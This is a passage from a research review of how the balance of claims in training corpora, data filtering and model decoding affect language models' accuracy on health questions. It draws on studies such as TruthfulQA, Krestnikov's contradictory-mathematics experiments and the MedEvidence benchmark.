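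Research on political questions suggests that models' answers can closely follow the balance of views in their training text, even where people disagree. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the corpora behind three families of open models and classified their stance on eight issues, such as migration and social welfare. They then asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 political statements. The average correlation between the stance of the text and the stance of the model was 0.88. They measured stance with the support ratio, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

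Part of the difference between 0.28 and 0.88 is probably noise, because the medical study had only two answers per claim from each model, while Ceron and colleagues collected 2,160 answers to each statement. Post-training may explain some of the rest. OLMo 3 was the one model whose post-training data Ceron and colleagues could examine, and those data leaned the same way as the pretraining corpus, often more strongly. With famous medical falsehoods, by contrast, developers try to train a model not to repeat the false claims in its corpus.

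Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that the political result doesn't prove the corpora caused the models' stances. The corpora's stances were also so similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, that a model would seem to follow almost any of the corpora, including ones it wasn't trained on.

### What a direct test would need

Experts have settled most of the twelve medical claims, though the public still disputes them. These claims can therefore show how much false text a corpus holds on settled questions, but not whether it holds more on unsettled ones. Magnet therapy for arthritis may be an exception because its trials are few and small, and it has the highest ratio in Dolma. But fluoride has the second highest, and researchers have studied fluoridated water in whole populations for decades.

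A direct test needs to measure how far experts agree on each claim, what share of the text endorses it, and how often a model trained on that text gets it wrong. A researcher could first check whether the text is further from the evidence where experts agree less, then compare claims whose text is equally skewed. If models still make more errors on the unsettled claims, the text can't fully explain the errors, and poor weighing of evidence or bad reference answers become more likely causes.

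The support ratio would need changing for this purpose, because it has no category for documents that call the evidence too weak to judge. Suppose that 100 documents discuss whether magnesium helps sleep, and 60 say it does, 10 say it doesn't and 30 say that nobody knows. The ratio is 60 out of 70, or 86 per cent, if those 30 count as taking no side, and 60 per cent if they count as opposition. Neither figure shows that 30 per cent of the documents give the best available answer, so a researcher should report that share separately.

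The test would also need many more claims, about 100 for a good chance of detecting a correlation as weak as 0.28. Suitable lists are starting to appear. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) assembles about 45,000 clinical claims, grades about 20,600 of them for certainty of evidence, and identifies some as settled, contested or reversed by later research. But nearly all of its very-low-certainty claims (4,955 of 5,023) come from a single source, so a model could seem to detect weak evidence when it has only detected that source's style. Nobody seems to have combined such a list with support ratios and error rates.

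### Nutrition and fitness pages on the web

Without support ratios for nutrition, the closest evidence comes from studies in which researchers graded web pages by hand. *Quality and accuracy of online nutrition-related information* (Denniss, Lindberg and McNaughton, 2023) reviewed 64 such studies, most of them about websites and the rest about social media. Of the 47 studies that assessed accuracy, 23 (49 per cent) reached an unfavourable conclusion. This is a share of studies, so it doesn't mean that half of all nutrition pages are wrong. One reviewer classed each study by the overall tone of its conclusions. A second did the same for a fifth of the studies, and the two agreed 76 per cent of the time.

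Another review, *Content accuracy and readability of dietary advice available on webpages* (Fappa and Micheli, 2024), covered 29 studies, most of which compared pages with official guidelines. It reports inconsistent information on 16 to 49.6 per cent of sites, and on 54 to 94 per cent of weight-loss sites. The 49.6 per cent comes from a study of diets for kidney disease and is the share of pages that scored poorly on a general quality checklist. In the same study, 73.2 per cent of pages were accurate. The weight-loss figures are the shares of sites with at least one unsubstantiated claim.

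Some of the other figures are inflated because they count omissions as errors. An omission may leave a reader badly informed, but it doesn't add a false statement to a corpus. Denniss and colleagues found that 14 of the 47 accuracy studies took comprehensiveness into account, and that some treated missing information as false. In one study of advice for pregnant women, 46 per cent of pages left out foods to avoid, but only 9 per cent were wrong about them.

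Both reviews rate weight-loss pages worst, which weakens the argument that text is less accurate where experts disagree. Specialists disagree about which diet is easiest to keep to, but they agree that people lose weight when they eat less energy than they use, and that most products promising fast results don't work. Supplements did equally badly in the earlier review, where all three studies that assessed accuracy reached unfavourable conclusions. Weight-loss products and supplements are both large industries, and Denniss and colleagues suggest that the errors may reflect companies' misleading claims about their products. Commercial interest could therefore explain the errors better than weak expert agreement does, although the two often occur together because companies can make bolder claims where little evidence contradicts them.

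Four studies in the earlier review found commercial sites less accurate than other publishers, but one found that commercial health channels published the most accurate information. Government sites were the most accurate in some studies and the least accurate in others. A developer who removed all commercial pages from a corpus would lose some accurate text as well as inaccurate text.

There is less evidence about fitness. In a study of Spanish-language weight-loss sites, 94 per cent made unsubstantiated claims, and about 44 per cent of all the sites made such claims about physical activity. Denniss and colleagues found only one study on the accuracy or quality of sports nutrition pages, and it rated them poorly. But in one study in Fappa and Micheli's review, sports nutrition pages scored significantly higher on a quality checklist than pages about herbs for the common cold. None of these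 studies covers the training plans, recovery methods and stretching advice that people ask chatbots about.

The reviews describe what a person finds through a search engine, which differs from what a corpus contains. Of the 29 studies that Fappa and Micheli covered, eight excluded pages that try to sell a product, eight excluded material for professionals, such as scientific papers, and ten excluded pages that require payment or registration. These exclusions removed much of the most biased text and much of the most expert text. A web crawler, the program that collects pages for a corpus, picks up both product pages and freely available papers. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that shopping sites are the largest category among the million most visited websites, at 18.6 per cent. No one knows how much of the health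 text in any corpus is supplement marketing.

### Filtering, duplicates and paywalls

For *TheBlueScrubs-v1, a comprehensive curated medical dataset derived from the internet*, Felipe, Garcia and colleagues (2025) extracted the clearly medical documents from a 627-billion-token web corpus and got about 25 billion tokens, or 4 per cent. PubMed, the main public database of biomedical papers, supplies about 10 billion. A model trained on both therefore gets more of its medical text from the general web than from the research literature. About 11 billion of the 25 billion tokens concerned cancer, which supports Eickhoff's suggestion that chatbots do well on cancer because so much has been written about it.

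Developers don't use everything they collect. FineWeb, a widely used open corpus, combines 96 snapshots of the web into 15 trillion tokens, according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). Its stricter version, FineWeb-Edu, keeps only pages that a small model, trained on a larger model's ratings, rates as educational. That leaves 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9 per cent of FineWeb, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

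Such filters probably raise the share of expert text. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages by topic and format and found that two popular filters increased the proportion of health pages, academic writing and encyclopedia-style articles. They did not list sports and fitness, which they treat as a separate topic, among the subjects that gained. If pages about exercise are less likely to pass the filters, a model may learn about exercise from a smaller and less scholarly selection of text than it does about medicine.

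However, quality filters do not check whether text is true. One of the two filters favours text that resembles a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. A fluent article on how magnesium calms the nerves could easily pass, while a terse table of trial results might not. In *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), the same filter cut a medical subset from 433 billion tokens to 205 billion. Filters also differ in what they favour. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) listed the thousand web domains that each of two common filters favoured most, and only 368 were on both lists.

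Attempts to score accuracy have not solved this problem. Felipe and colleagues had a Llama model rate their medical documents for precision and factual detail, and 68 per cent got full marks. Three clinicians checked 60 documents for relevance and safety, but not for precision, which they could not judge consistently without reference material. The high marks therefore depend on a model that learned from similar text.

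Removing duplicates can shift the balance of claims in either direction. Suppose 40 hospital websites carry the same health-service leaflet saying that a supplement doesn't work, and 40 bloggers each write an article saying it does. The support ratio is 50 per cent. If the developer keeps one copy of the leaflet, the ratio rises to 40 out of 41, or 98 per cent, because the blog posts are worded differently and all remain. When shops copy a manufacturer's sales text, the same procedure removes repeated marketing instead. FineWeb's developers removed duplicates only within each snapshot, so a page that stayed online for years could still appear dozens of times. This gives old pages more weight than new ones, including old pages whose advice has since changed.

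Paywalls remove expert text more predictably, because a crawler normally gets only the abstract of a paywalled article. *MedLLM* (2026) describes PubMed text as dominated by this kind of writing, with too little of the explanatory style people use when they ask about health. An abstract usually states the main result, while doubts about missing data or a poor comparison group appear later in the paper. A model could therefore learn many findings without the reasons to distrust them. Developers can buy access to the full text, but outsiders rarely know which texts a developer has bought.

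Website owners can also use a file called robots.txt to ask AI companies' crawlers to stay away, and reliable publishers do so far more often than misinformation sites. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites. Among those with such a file, 60.0 per cent of the reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 per cent of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites had been 23 per cent in September 2023.

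Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar gap. About 55 per cent of news outlets rated high for factual reporting blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with about 4 per cent of those rated low and 4 per cent of shopping sites. If a corpus started with equal amounts of text from high-rated and low-rated outlets, then lost 55 per cent of the high-rated text and 4 per cent of the low-rated text, 68 per cent of the remaining text would come from low-rated outlets.

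The effect on health text is probably smaller than these figures for news outlets suggest, though neither study measured hospitals, journals or health charities separately. Only 9 per cent of education sites barred OpenAI's crawler, and developers can keep pages they collected before the restrictions. The share of FineWeb text that passed the educational filter rose slightly, from 8.3 per cent before 2022 to 9.7 per cent since, although Bouchaud and Ramaciotti had thought its educational quality might have fallen. That filter doesn't check facts, so the result can't rule out a decline in accuracy.

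### Errors that survive an official correction

Outdated text can mislead a model even when the right answer is not in dispute. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, studied mistakes that the responsible body had corrected. For example, the French version of a European Union directive on drivers' working time said that employers must keep records for at least one year, and a later notice corrected this to two. The original stays online, and the notice is a separate document. In one legal dataset, 1,989 of 2,082 corrected passages (95.5 per cent) still had the erroneous wording.

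Gracia wrote 59 questions whose answers depend on whether a person has read the original or the corrected text, and put them to five models without supplying any documents. Of the 295 answers, 167 matched neither version, one was "don't know", and 127 matched one version or the other. Of those 127, 57 (45 per cent) repeated the original error. The largest model did no better than the smallest. All five models answered that a safety test for plastics that touch food was not mandatory, as in the original text, although the corrected text requires it.

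These questions did not involve weak expert agreement, so weak agreement isn't necessary for a model to repeat a false statement. It is less clear that the training text caused the errors, because the models might have guessed. A share of 45 per cent is close to what a model would produce by choosing between the two versions at random. Gracia also compared a model trained on legal text with the model it was built from, and the extra legal training did not make it prefer the erroneous passages. The study included no control questions about passages that were never corrected, and an AI model did nearly all of the reading and grading.

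The study's findings on retracted papers matter more for health. Gracia searched the scientific part of Dolma for 18,553 retracted papers in health and biology and found about 8,831 of them, or 48 per cent. In a sample of retracted papers from all fields, 79 per cent had no mention of the retraction anywhere in that part of the corpus. Retracted papers don't always have false findings, since journals also retract for plagiarism or duplicate publication, but errors or unreliable results were among the reasons in 27 per cent of cases. Anyone who calculates support ratios for supplements will need to check papers against a list of retractions, or some of the apparent expert support will come from retracted studies.

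## How a model settles on an answer when its training text conflicts

The argument's first premise is that a model tends to reproduce the balance of claims in its training corpus. Experiments support a more complicated version, in which the outcome also depends on whether the false claims resemble one another and on what kind of writer seems to have written a passage.

### From shares of text to answers

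Suppose 100 documents, alike in style and source, discuss whether a supplement works, and 70 answer yes while 30 answer no. The best possible predictor of this text gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, because any other figure would raise its average penalty, as in the magnesium example. This is frequency matching, and the result is the same whether the 70 documents are right or wrong.

The answers people read depend on how the chatbot's software chooses words from the model's probabilities. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, matching the split in its training text. If the software picks answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, about 70 in every 100 people who ask will read "yes". If it always picks the most likely answer, all 100 will, and the minority answer in the text never appears. A setting called temperature allows results in between. At a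 temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, which raises the probability of "yes" from 0.7 to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84.

Always choosing the likeliest answer also removes errors that only a minority of the training text supports. In Dolma, 31 per cent of the documents that take a side on vaccines and autism support a link. A model that matched these frequencies exactly and always gave the likeliest answer would never assert one. It would always say that magnets help arthritis, because 66 per cent of the documents that take a side on that claim support it. Real models follow the majority less consistently. The answers of the small models that Jia and colleagues tested had a correlation of 0.28 with the support ratio. The correlation would have been about 0.83 if the models had endorsed exactly the three claims with majority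 support in Dolma.

### Evidence that frequency affects judgments

In *On Fact and Frequency*, Van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025) started with false statements about climate change that a model had correctly labelled false. They reworded each one to sound uncertain, for example by adding "It is believed that", and asked the model to label it again. In about a quarter of cases, versions of GPT-4o, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V2 no longer labelled the statement false.

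The researchers also asked each model to rate, from 1 to 100, how often people make such a statement. With every ten extra points, the odds that the model no longer called the statement false roughly doubled for GPT-4o and rose by about 60 per cent for DeepSeek and 28 per cent for Llama. The link was weak, especially for DeepSeek and Llama, and the ratings were the models' own estimates, not counts from a corpus. The wording of the statements might also explain part of the link. "Some people believe the earth is flat" is true, and phrases about belief changed the label about half the time. If models also rate such sentences as common, the ratings and the odds of a changed label would rise together even if frequency had no effect on the label.

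In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) counted how often the names of people and places appear in Dolma, then tested OLMo 2 models on pairs such as the footballer Diego Maradona and his little-known brother Raul. The models more often accepted that Diego has a sibling named Raul than that Raul has a sibling named Diego. They generally recognised a fact better when the more common name came first, though the difference was not significant when both names were common. Both versions state the same fact, so something other than its truth affected the models' answers. Because the study counted names rather than claims, it doesn't show that repeating a false claim makes a model accept it.

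*Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) tested the effect of repetition by training three models on 128 false statements about each of several invented facts. The models then asserted some of the falsehoods, but did not do so in a truthful control condition. Llama made 17 false assertions in reply to questions about a city. In ten of those cases, the true answer had a higher probability than the false one when the researchers scored both as complete answers. The same happened five times with Gemma and once with Qwen. A model therefore only approximately picks the most likely answer, because it writes its reply one piece at a time and can begin a sentence that leads to the false answer even when the true answer scores higher as a whole.

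### Why scattered errors do less damage

If a model always gives the most likely answer, a true answer that makes up 50 per cent of the relevant text easily beats five different errors at 10 per cent each, but only ties with a single error at 50 per cent. Even 20 per cent is enough against eight different errors at 10 per cent each. If the software instead draws answers at random, in proportion to their share of the text, half the replies will be wrong in the first two cases, whether the errors are all the same or different.

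Wrong answers to a question about a quantity can differ from one another. If careless writers give ten different wrong doses for creatine, the correct dose may still be the most common figure. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so every error adds to the same total. Three bloggers may give different reasons for saying that magnesium helps sleep (it relaxes the muscles, calms the nerves or raises melatonin, a hormone involved in sleep), but all three add to the count for "yes".

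Where consensus is thin, the correct answer may be a qualified one that people word in many ways, so no single wording is common. Suppose 40 per cent of documents say "yes, it works", and 60 per cent express doubt in six different wordings, such as "results are mixed" and "we need larger trials", each used in 10 per cent. A program that picked the most common wording would answer yes, even though most documents express doubt. Real models partly recognise paraphrases as equivalent, so this is an extreme case, but a slogan still has an advantage over a qualified statement.

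### Krestnikov's experiments

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) compared scattered and coherent errors by training small models from scratch on contradictory mathematics. A program wrote 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation, and each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the errors were random, so one solution might turn 6x + 15 − 4x into 2x + 11 and the next might contain an unrelated mistake. In another, a single false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem, such as always expanding a(b + c) as ab + c.

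Researchers usually measure a model's leaning towards the truth by comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer. Krestnikov points out that this is unfair when an error can take many forms. The random errors had an average of 12 possible forms per problem. A model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution 50 per cent and each form of error about 4 per cent, so the correct solution would win every comparison. Krestnikov therefore counted all the possible errors together:

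share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(false) over all possible errors)

A frequency-matching model scores exactly 50 per cent on this measure, no matter how many forms the errors take. The table gives the share for models of four sizes, measured by number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

| Parameters | Random errors | Coherent errors | Coherent errors, solutions of equal length |
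|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share was nine percentage points higher than frequency matching would predict when the errors were random, and no higher when they were coherent. On a second corpus, made with a different generator, its share was 59.4 per cent with random errors and 50.1 per cent with coherent ones. Comparing the correct solution with only one wrong answer, as is usual, would have made the effect of random errors look three to four times as large.

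Small models give some probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in their corpus, so their low figures do not mean that they leaned towards the errors in it. In a related test with an error-free corpus, a model with 3.5 million parameters gave the correct answer only 64.1 per cent of the probability, while one with 86 million gave it 99.7 per cent. The coherent figures are slightly below 50 per cent because the false solutions were shorter on average, and shorter strings get more probability.

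Krestnikov also trained larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The correct share was 54.5 to 56.8 per cent against random errors and 49.3 to 50.7 per cent against coherent ones, so the truth's advantage did not grow with model size.

Changing the proportions shows how much more damage coherent errors do than random ones. With four different random errors for every correct solution, frequency matching would give the correct solution a 20 per cent share, but the model with 86 million parameters gave it 36.1 per cent. The rest was split among at least four errors, an average of 16 per cent or less each. With coherent errors, the model usually favoured the more common rule. It favoured the false solution on 72 per cent of problems when 60 per cent of the solutions followed the false rule, and on 90 per cent when 80 per cent did.

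The solutions the models wrote themselves showed a similar gap. At 86 million parameters, 52.8 per cent were correct after training with random errors and 35.5 per cent after training with coherent ones. Krestnikov warns that some of this gap could arise because random errors split their probability among different wrong solutions, so the correct solution can be the most likely one even if its own probability hasn't risen.

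Errors can also be varied but predictable. In one corpus, a single digit in each problem determined which of ten errors appeared, and the larger models could learn the pattern. The correct share then fell to between 43.1 and 44.7 per cent. That might reflect lower confidence in the correct answer rather than a pull towards the false ones. The models still gave the correct solution a higher probability than the error that the digit selected.

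Krestnikov withdrew three claims from the paper's first version. The most important was that models filter out false systems more strongly when those systems are more complicated, because they are harder to compress. The main evidence was an experiment in which the correct solution won 47 per cent of comparisons when there was one false rule and 79 per cent when there were two. But the correct solution's share of the probability was almost unchanged, at 47.9 and 47.8 per cent, so the apparent gain came from splitting the errors' probability between two rules. A second experiment, which varied the number of constants in a false rule, found no increase either. The other withdrawn claims were that coherent errors push the correct share below chance, which was an effect of length, and that models of every size favour the truth.

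A false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem did lose to the correct solution, which had a share of 55.6 per cent at 86 million parameters. This result remains unexplained, but it may mean that consistency alone is not enough to protect an error.

### From mathematics to health

Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial chatbots, and applying the results to health myths is an inference. A model that learns how to multiply can predict thousands of correct solutions, including ones it has never seen. It has no similar rule for working out from the rest of its training text whether magnesium improves sleep, so the correct answer might not gain the extra nine points in health. The advantage from splitting errors should remain, because it depends only on how often each answer appears.

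Krestnikov's experiment closest to ordinary facts used 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. The false versions made the same substitutions throughout the corpus, so that "France" always became "Japan". Models trained on equal amounts of true and false text gave the true paragraph a higher probability in only 46 to 49 per cent of pairs. The models therefore did not favour truth over consistent falsehoods in natural prose either, though they had no more than 86 million parameters and almost none of the pairs matched in length.

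The experiments also used the same style for true and false text. On the web, a page that sells turmeric capsules looks different from a systematic review, and a model could learn from the difference. Every mathematical problem had a correct solution in the corpus, but for an unsettled health question, "yes" and "no" may both be wrong, and documents that give the careful answer may be rare.

### TruthfulQA and popular misconceptions

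In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely given the model's training text. They contrast it with errors a model makes because it has not learned well enough. When they asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, for 1241 × 123, it replied "14812" instead of 152,643. Better learning should remove such mistakes but make imitative falsehoods more common, because the model becomes better at predicting what people write.

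TruthfulQA is a test of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. Lin and colleagues tried their early questions on GPT-3 and kept the 437 that it did not consistently get right, then wrote another 380 without trying them first. GPT-3 replied that coughing can help when asked whether it can stop a heart attack. With the most favourable prompt, GPT-3 was truthful on 58 per cent of questions, compared with 94 per cent for a person who could use the internet. "No comment" counts as truthful, and only 21 per cent of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87 per cent of the person's.

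Within most families of models, the larger ones were less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family did 17 per cent worse than one a sixtieth of its size. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied only "You smash a mirror", and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. To check whether the style of the questions had confused the larger models, Lin and colleagues also wrote questions in the same form that did not involve misconceptions. Larger models did better on those, which supports the explanation that the errors came from imitating the training text.

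The trend has since reversed. Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, compared 63 models that had only been pretrained. In one older family, Pythia, TruthfulQA scores fell as scores on a test of everyday reasoning rose, with a correlation of −0.989 across eight models. Among larger models from several families, the two scores rose together. The turning point ranged from 0.12 billion to 7 billion parameters across families. Two families, Phi and Qwen3, showed no decline at any size, which Amin attributes to their more carefully chosen training text. That would fit the first premise, although other parts of the training process also changed between generations of Qwen.

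In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025), the benchmark's creators agreed that the original trend no longer held. They thought Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model they tested, probably performed close to human level. Models without post-training still scored well below chatbots of similar general ability, so post-training seems to remove many imitative falsehoods, at least where developers know the right answer.

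Recent TruthfulQA scores are high but hard to interpret. Wizwand's *Trustworthiness Evaluation on TruthfulQA* (2026) lists 81.88 for Qwen3-235B and 79.68 for DeepSeek-V3.2. But *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6 per cent on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Several wrong options were often paraphrases of one another, so the odd one out was a good guess.

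The creators responded with a version that has only two options per question. Most models scored slightly higher on it, which suggests that they had not relied on the trick. However, according to *Judging by the cover*, a basic statistical model can still separate true from false answers in the new version without the questions, using six surface features that include length, hedging and the number of negations.

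TruthfulQA deals almost entirely with settled questions. An outside checker who chose between a true and a false answer to 100 of them disagreed with Lin and colleagues on only seven. The test shows that models can repeat misconceptions that experts reject, and that later models do so less. It offers little evidence about how models answer questions on magnesium or red meat, where a test author would struggle to write the true answers.

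### Personas

If a model only matched how often each answer to a question appeared in its training text, learning the correct answer to one question would not help it avoid a misconception about another. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models also learn which kinds of writer tend to be right. The BBC and the New York Times, for example, write in a similar formal style and agree on many facts. A model could group such sources into a "truthful persona", infer from a prompt whether such a writer is likely to reply, and continue the text accordingly.

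The researchers tested this on Alpaca, a small chatbot from 2023. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity, to predict whether Alpaca would answer a TruthfulQA question truthfully. The probe did better than chance before Alpaca had written a word, with an F1 score of about 65 per cent. The wording of a question apparently influenced whether Alpaca answered it truthfully.

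The researchers then trained Alpaca on true answers to four-fifths of the questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. Human graders judged 58.0 per cent of its answers truthful, up from 31.7 per cent before the training. Training on false answers lowered the share to 6.7 per cent. Truthfulness also improved on groups of subjects left out of training entirely, including one that contained health and nutrition. Training on ordinary trivia and search questions did not help, so practice at answering questions did not cause the improvement.

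Part of the gain may come from the model learning to answer "no", which Joshi and colleagues acknowledge is often correct because many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54.2 to 59.4 per cent, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 30.7 per cent. Outside TruthfulQA, then, there is stronger evidence that training can make a model generally less truthful than that it can make one more truthful.

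In a simpler experiment, invented authors wrote equations with symbols that each had a true and a false meaning. When some authors were nearly always right and others nearly always wrong, a small model could predict how a reliable author would use a symbol, even if that author had never used it in training. When each author was right about different symbols, the model's predictions were erratic. Both corpora contained correct equations for every symbol, so the model needed a recognisable group of reliable authors as well as correct text.

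The small model's internal activity contained both the true and the false answer, whichever one it gave. Joshi and colleagues suggest that post-training may therefore only have to change which answer a model selects. *Represented but misread* (2026) found something similar in larger models. Probes could perfectly separate true from false negated statements about cities and countries, but two models that had only been pretrained used this information poorly in their answers, and one tended to label true statements false and false statements true. Training on example answers corrected the replies, and the probes did as well as before.

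Personas could explain how weak expert agreement causes errors even when the balance of text is no worse. Hospitals, journals and serious newspapers mostly agree about vaccines, so a model that follows reliable writers will usually be right. Apparently reliable sources disagree about magnesium and red meat, as earlier sections described. Joshi and colleagues concede that truthful writers do not agree on every fact. Two claims with the same support ratio could therefore get different answers, depending on whether the reliable sources agree. Nobody seems to have tested this with health claims.

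### What is true and what sounds true

A model that relies on such cues could follow what sounds true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in OLMo 3, an open model whose developers saved many versions during pretraining. The researchers gave each version a list of obvious claims labeled "true" or "false", then asked it to label a claim whose truth and plausibility conflict. For example, "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury" sounds false but is true, and "Frogs are reptiles" may sound true but is false.

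On this test, OLMo 3 switched abruptly back and forth between following the truth and following plausibility, rather than improving steadily. Wen and colleagues found similar switches on other tests that offer a tempting shortcut. On one that used simple arithmetic, the model with 32 billion parameters scored 81 per cent after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. Random noise is an unlikely cause, because scores on ordinary tests remained stable and a single extra step of training made almost no difference.

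The researchers think that general solutions and shallow shortcuts compete for limited space in a model, and that the latest training text may determine which one the model uses. Larger models avoided the shortcuts more often, but not always. In a small experiment on the arithmetic shortcut, the researchers could steadily push a model toward either the shortcut or the general solution by choosing its training text.

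The result is at most suggestive for health claims. The obvious truths in the labelled examples also sounded true, so the examples fit both a rule of choosing what is true and a rule of choosing what sounds true. A version that failed may have encoded the facts about Mercury but applied the wrong rule. Chatbots also go through post-training, which might remove the switching. Still, a model that relied on plausibility would do badly on supplements, because sellers can offer a believable mechanism for almost any product.

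### Errors from too little text

A language model can give false answers even when its training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues assume such a corpus in their theory of why models get birthdays wrong. They compare writing statements with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do this easier task if a statement counts as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of false statements must be at least about twice its error rate on the easier task. A person's name doesn't indicate their date of birth, so a model cannot judge statements about birthdays it has never seen, and it will write false ones.

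A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but pretraining discourages this because people who write about someone's birthday usually give the date. To predict such text well, a model has to produce dates about as often as people do, even for birthdays it has not learned. Kalai and colleagues show that training to minimise cross-entropy tends to produce this match, a form of calibration, and that a calibrated model must make errors in such cases.

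The number of errors depends on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If many items in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more that the sample missed. With probability of at least 99 per cent, the model's error rate is at least

singleton rate − 2/*W* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where *W* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any of the questions, *N* is the number of training examples and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays *W* is 364. With a singleton rate of 20 per cent and 100 million examples, a perfectly calibrated model would get at least 18 per cent wrong. With only a million examples, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8 per cent, though the true rate could be much higher.

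For a yes-or-no question *W* is 1, so the formula subtracts 2 and the minimum error rate falls below zero. The birthday result therefore doesn't show that a model must make errors on "Does magnesium improve sleep?" It applies to details with many possible wrong values, such as the dose in a particular trial or the number of people who took part. A chatbot could correctly say that the evidence on magnesium is weak and then invent the size of a study.

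More training text helps a model learn facts that its sources agree on, but it doesn't settle questions on which they conflict. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears so often. But if a corpus has 70 documents in favour of a supplement for every 30 against, adding thousands more in the same proportion only brings the model's estimate of the share in favour closer to 0.7.

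Both problems can affect the same subject when consensus is thin. Suppose a plant extract has been studied in two small trials and advertised on a thousand shop pages. A model may repeat the shops' main claim every time it is asked, but give a different wrong figure for the trials each time. An auditor who added these errors together could not tell how many came from misleading text. Comparing the answers of several models, as the first section suggested, would help only if the question has many possible wrong answers. Two models that guess "yes" or "no" at random will agree half the time, but if two models give the same wrong dose out of 50 possible doses, they probably learned it from the same text.

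## Whether supplying studies or search results helps

If a model gets a health question wrong because its training text is unbalanced, giving it the relevant studies should help. If it instead weighs evidence badly, it should still make mistakes when given the studies, mostly where those studies are weak. Errors would then be most common on unsettled questions even if the claims in its training text were perfectly balanced.

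### Answering from the studies behind a review

In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on 284 questions, a set they named MedEvidence. They based the questions on individual findings from 100 systematic reviews by Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical treatments. Each question compares an outcome under two treatments, and a model could answer "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data". The Cochrane reviewers' conclusion was the reference answer. With each question, the model received the studies that the reviewers had relied on, as full text where this was free to use and otherwise as abstracts.

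The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4 per cent of questions, and GPT-4.1 on 60.4 per cent. Models that reason at length before answering did not consistently do better, and extra medical training usually made a model worse. Eight of the 24 models often failed to give an answer in the required form, so the results of the stronger models are more informative than the averages. Accuracy rose steadily with the certainty reviewers had assigned to the evidence under GRADE.

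The balance of claims in the training corpus is unlikely to explain this pattern. One question was whether draining the abdomen after surgery changes how often pockets of lymph fluid form. Hardly anyone outside surgery writes about that, so there is little popular text that could have skewed the model's answer, and the model had the trials in its prompt. Some models had probably also seen the Cochrane reviews during pretraining, which should have helped. The corpus could still have a more general effect, because writers seldom conclude that nobody knows, and a model may learn from them to reach definite conclusions on every subject.

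All 24 models got the drainage question wrong. DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect", noting that one trial pointed towards fewer pockets with drainage and the other found no significant difference. The reviewers had pooled both trials' data and found no difference overall. DeepSeek V3's answer was too uncertain because the model compared the trials' conclusions instead of combining their data.

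All 24 also failed, but in the other direction, on a question about whether daily testing of schoolchildren exposed to Covid-19 leads to more infections than ten days of isolation. DeepSeek V3, which had the full text of the trial in its prompt, answered "no difference", citing a rate ratio of 0.96 with a confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.22. That interval is compatible with anything from a quarter fewer infections to a fifth more. The reviewers called the effect uncertain for this reason and because many schools had not supplied test results for staff. DeepSeek V3 also quoted the figure for symptomatic infections, although the question was about all infections.

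On MedEvidence, DeepSeek V3 answered 92.45 per cent of questions correctly when every study agreed with the review's conclusion, and 41.21 per cent when none did. Polzak and colleagues take this as a sign that models can't judge the quality of evidence. The figures need careful reading, though, because the researchers gave DeepSeek V3 one study at a time and counted the study as agreeing if the model then chose the reference answer. Where a question had only one study, this was nearly the same test twice, so a large gap was almost guaranteed. Where it had several, the 41.21 per cent could even reflect well on the model, since it reached the right answer from a set of studies after failing on each of them alone. The link between accuracy and certainty is better evidence, because Cochrane reviewers assigned the certainty grades.

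### Reluctance to answer "uncertain"

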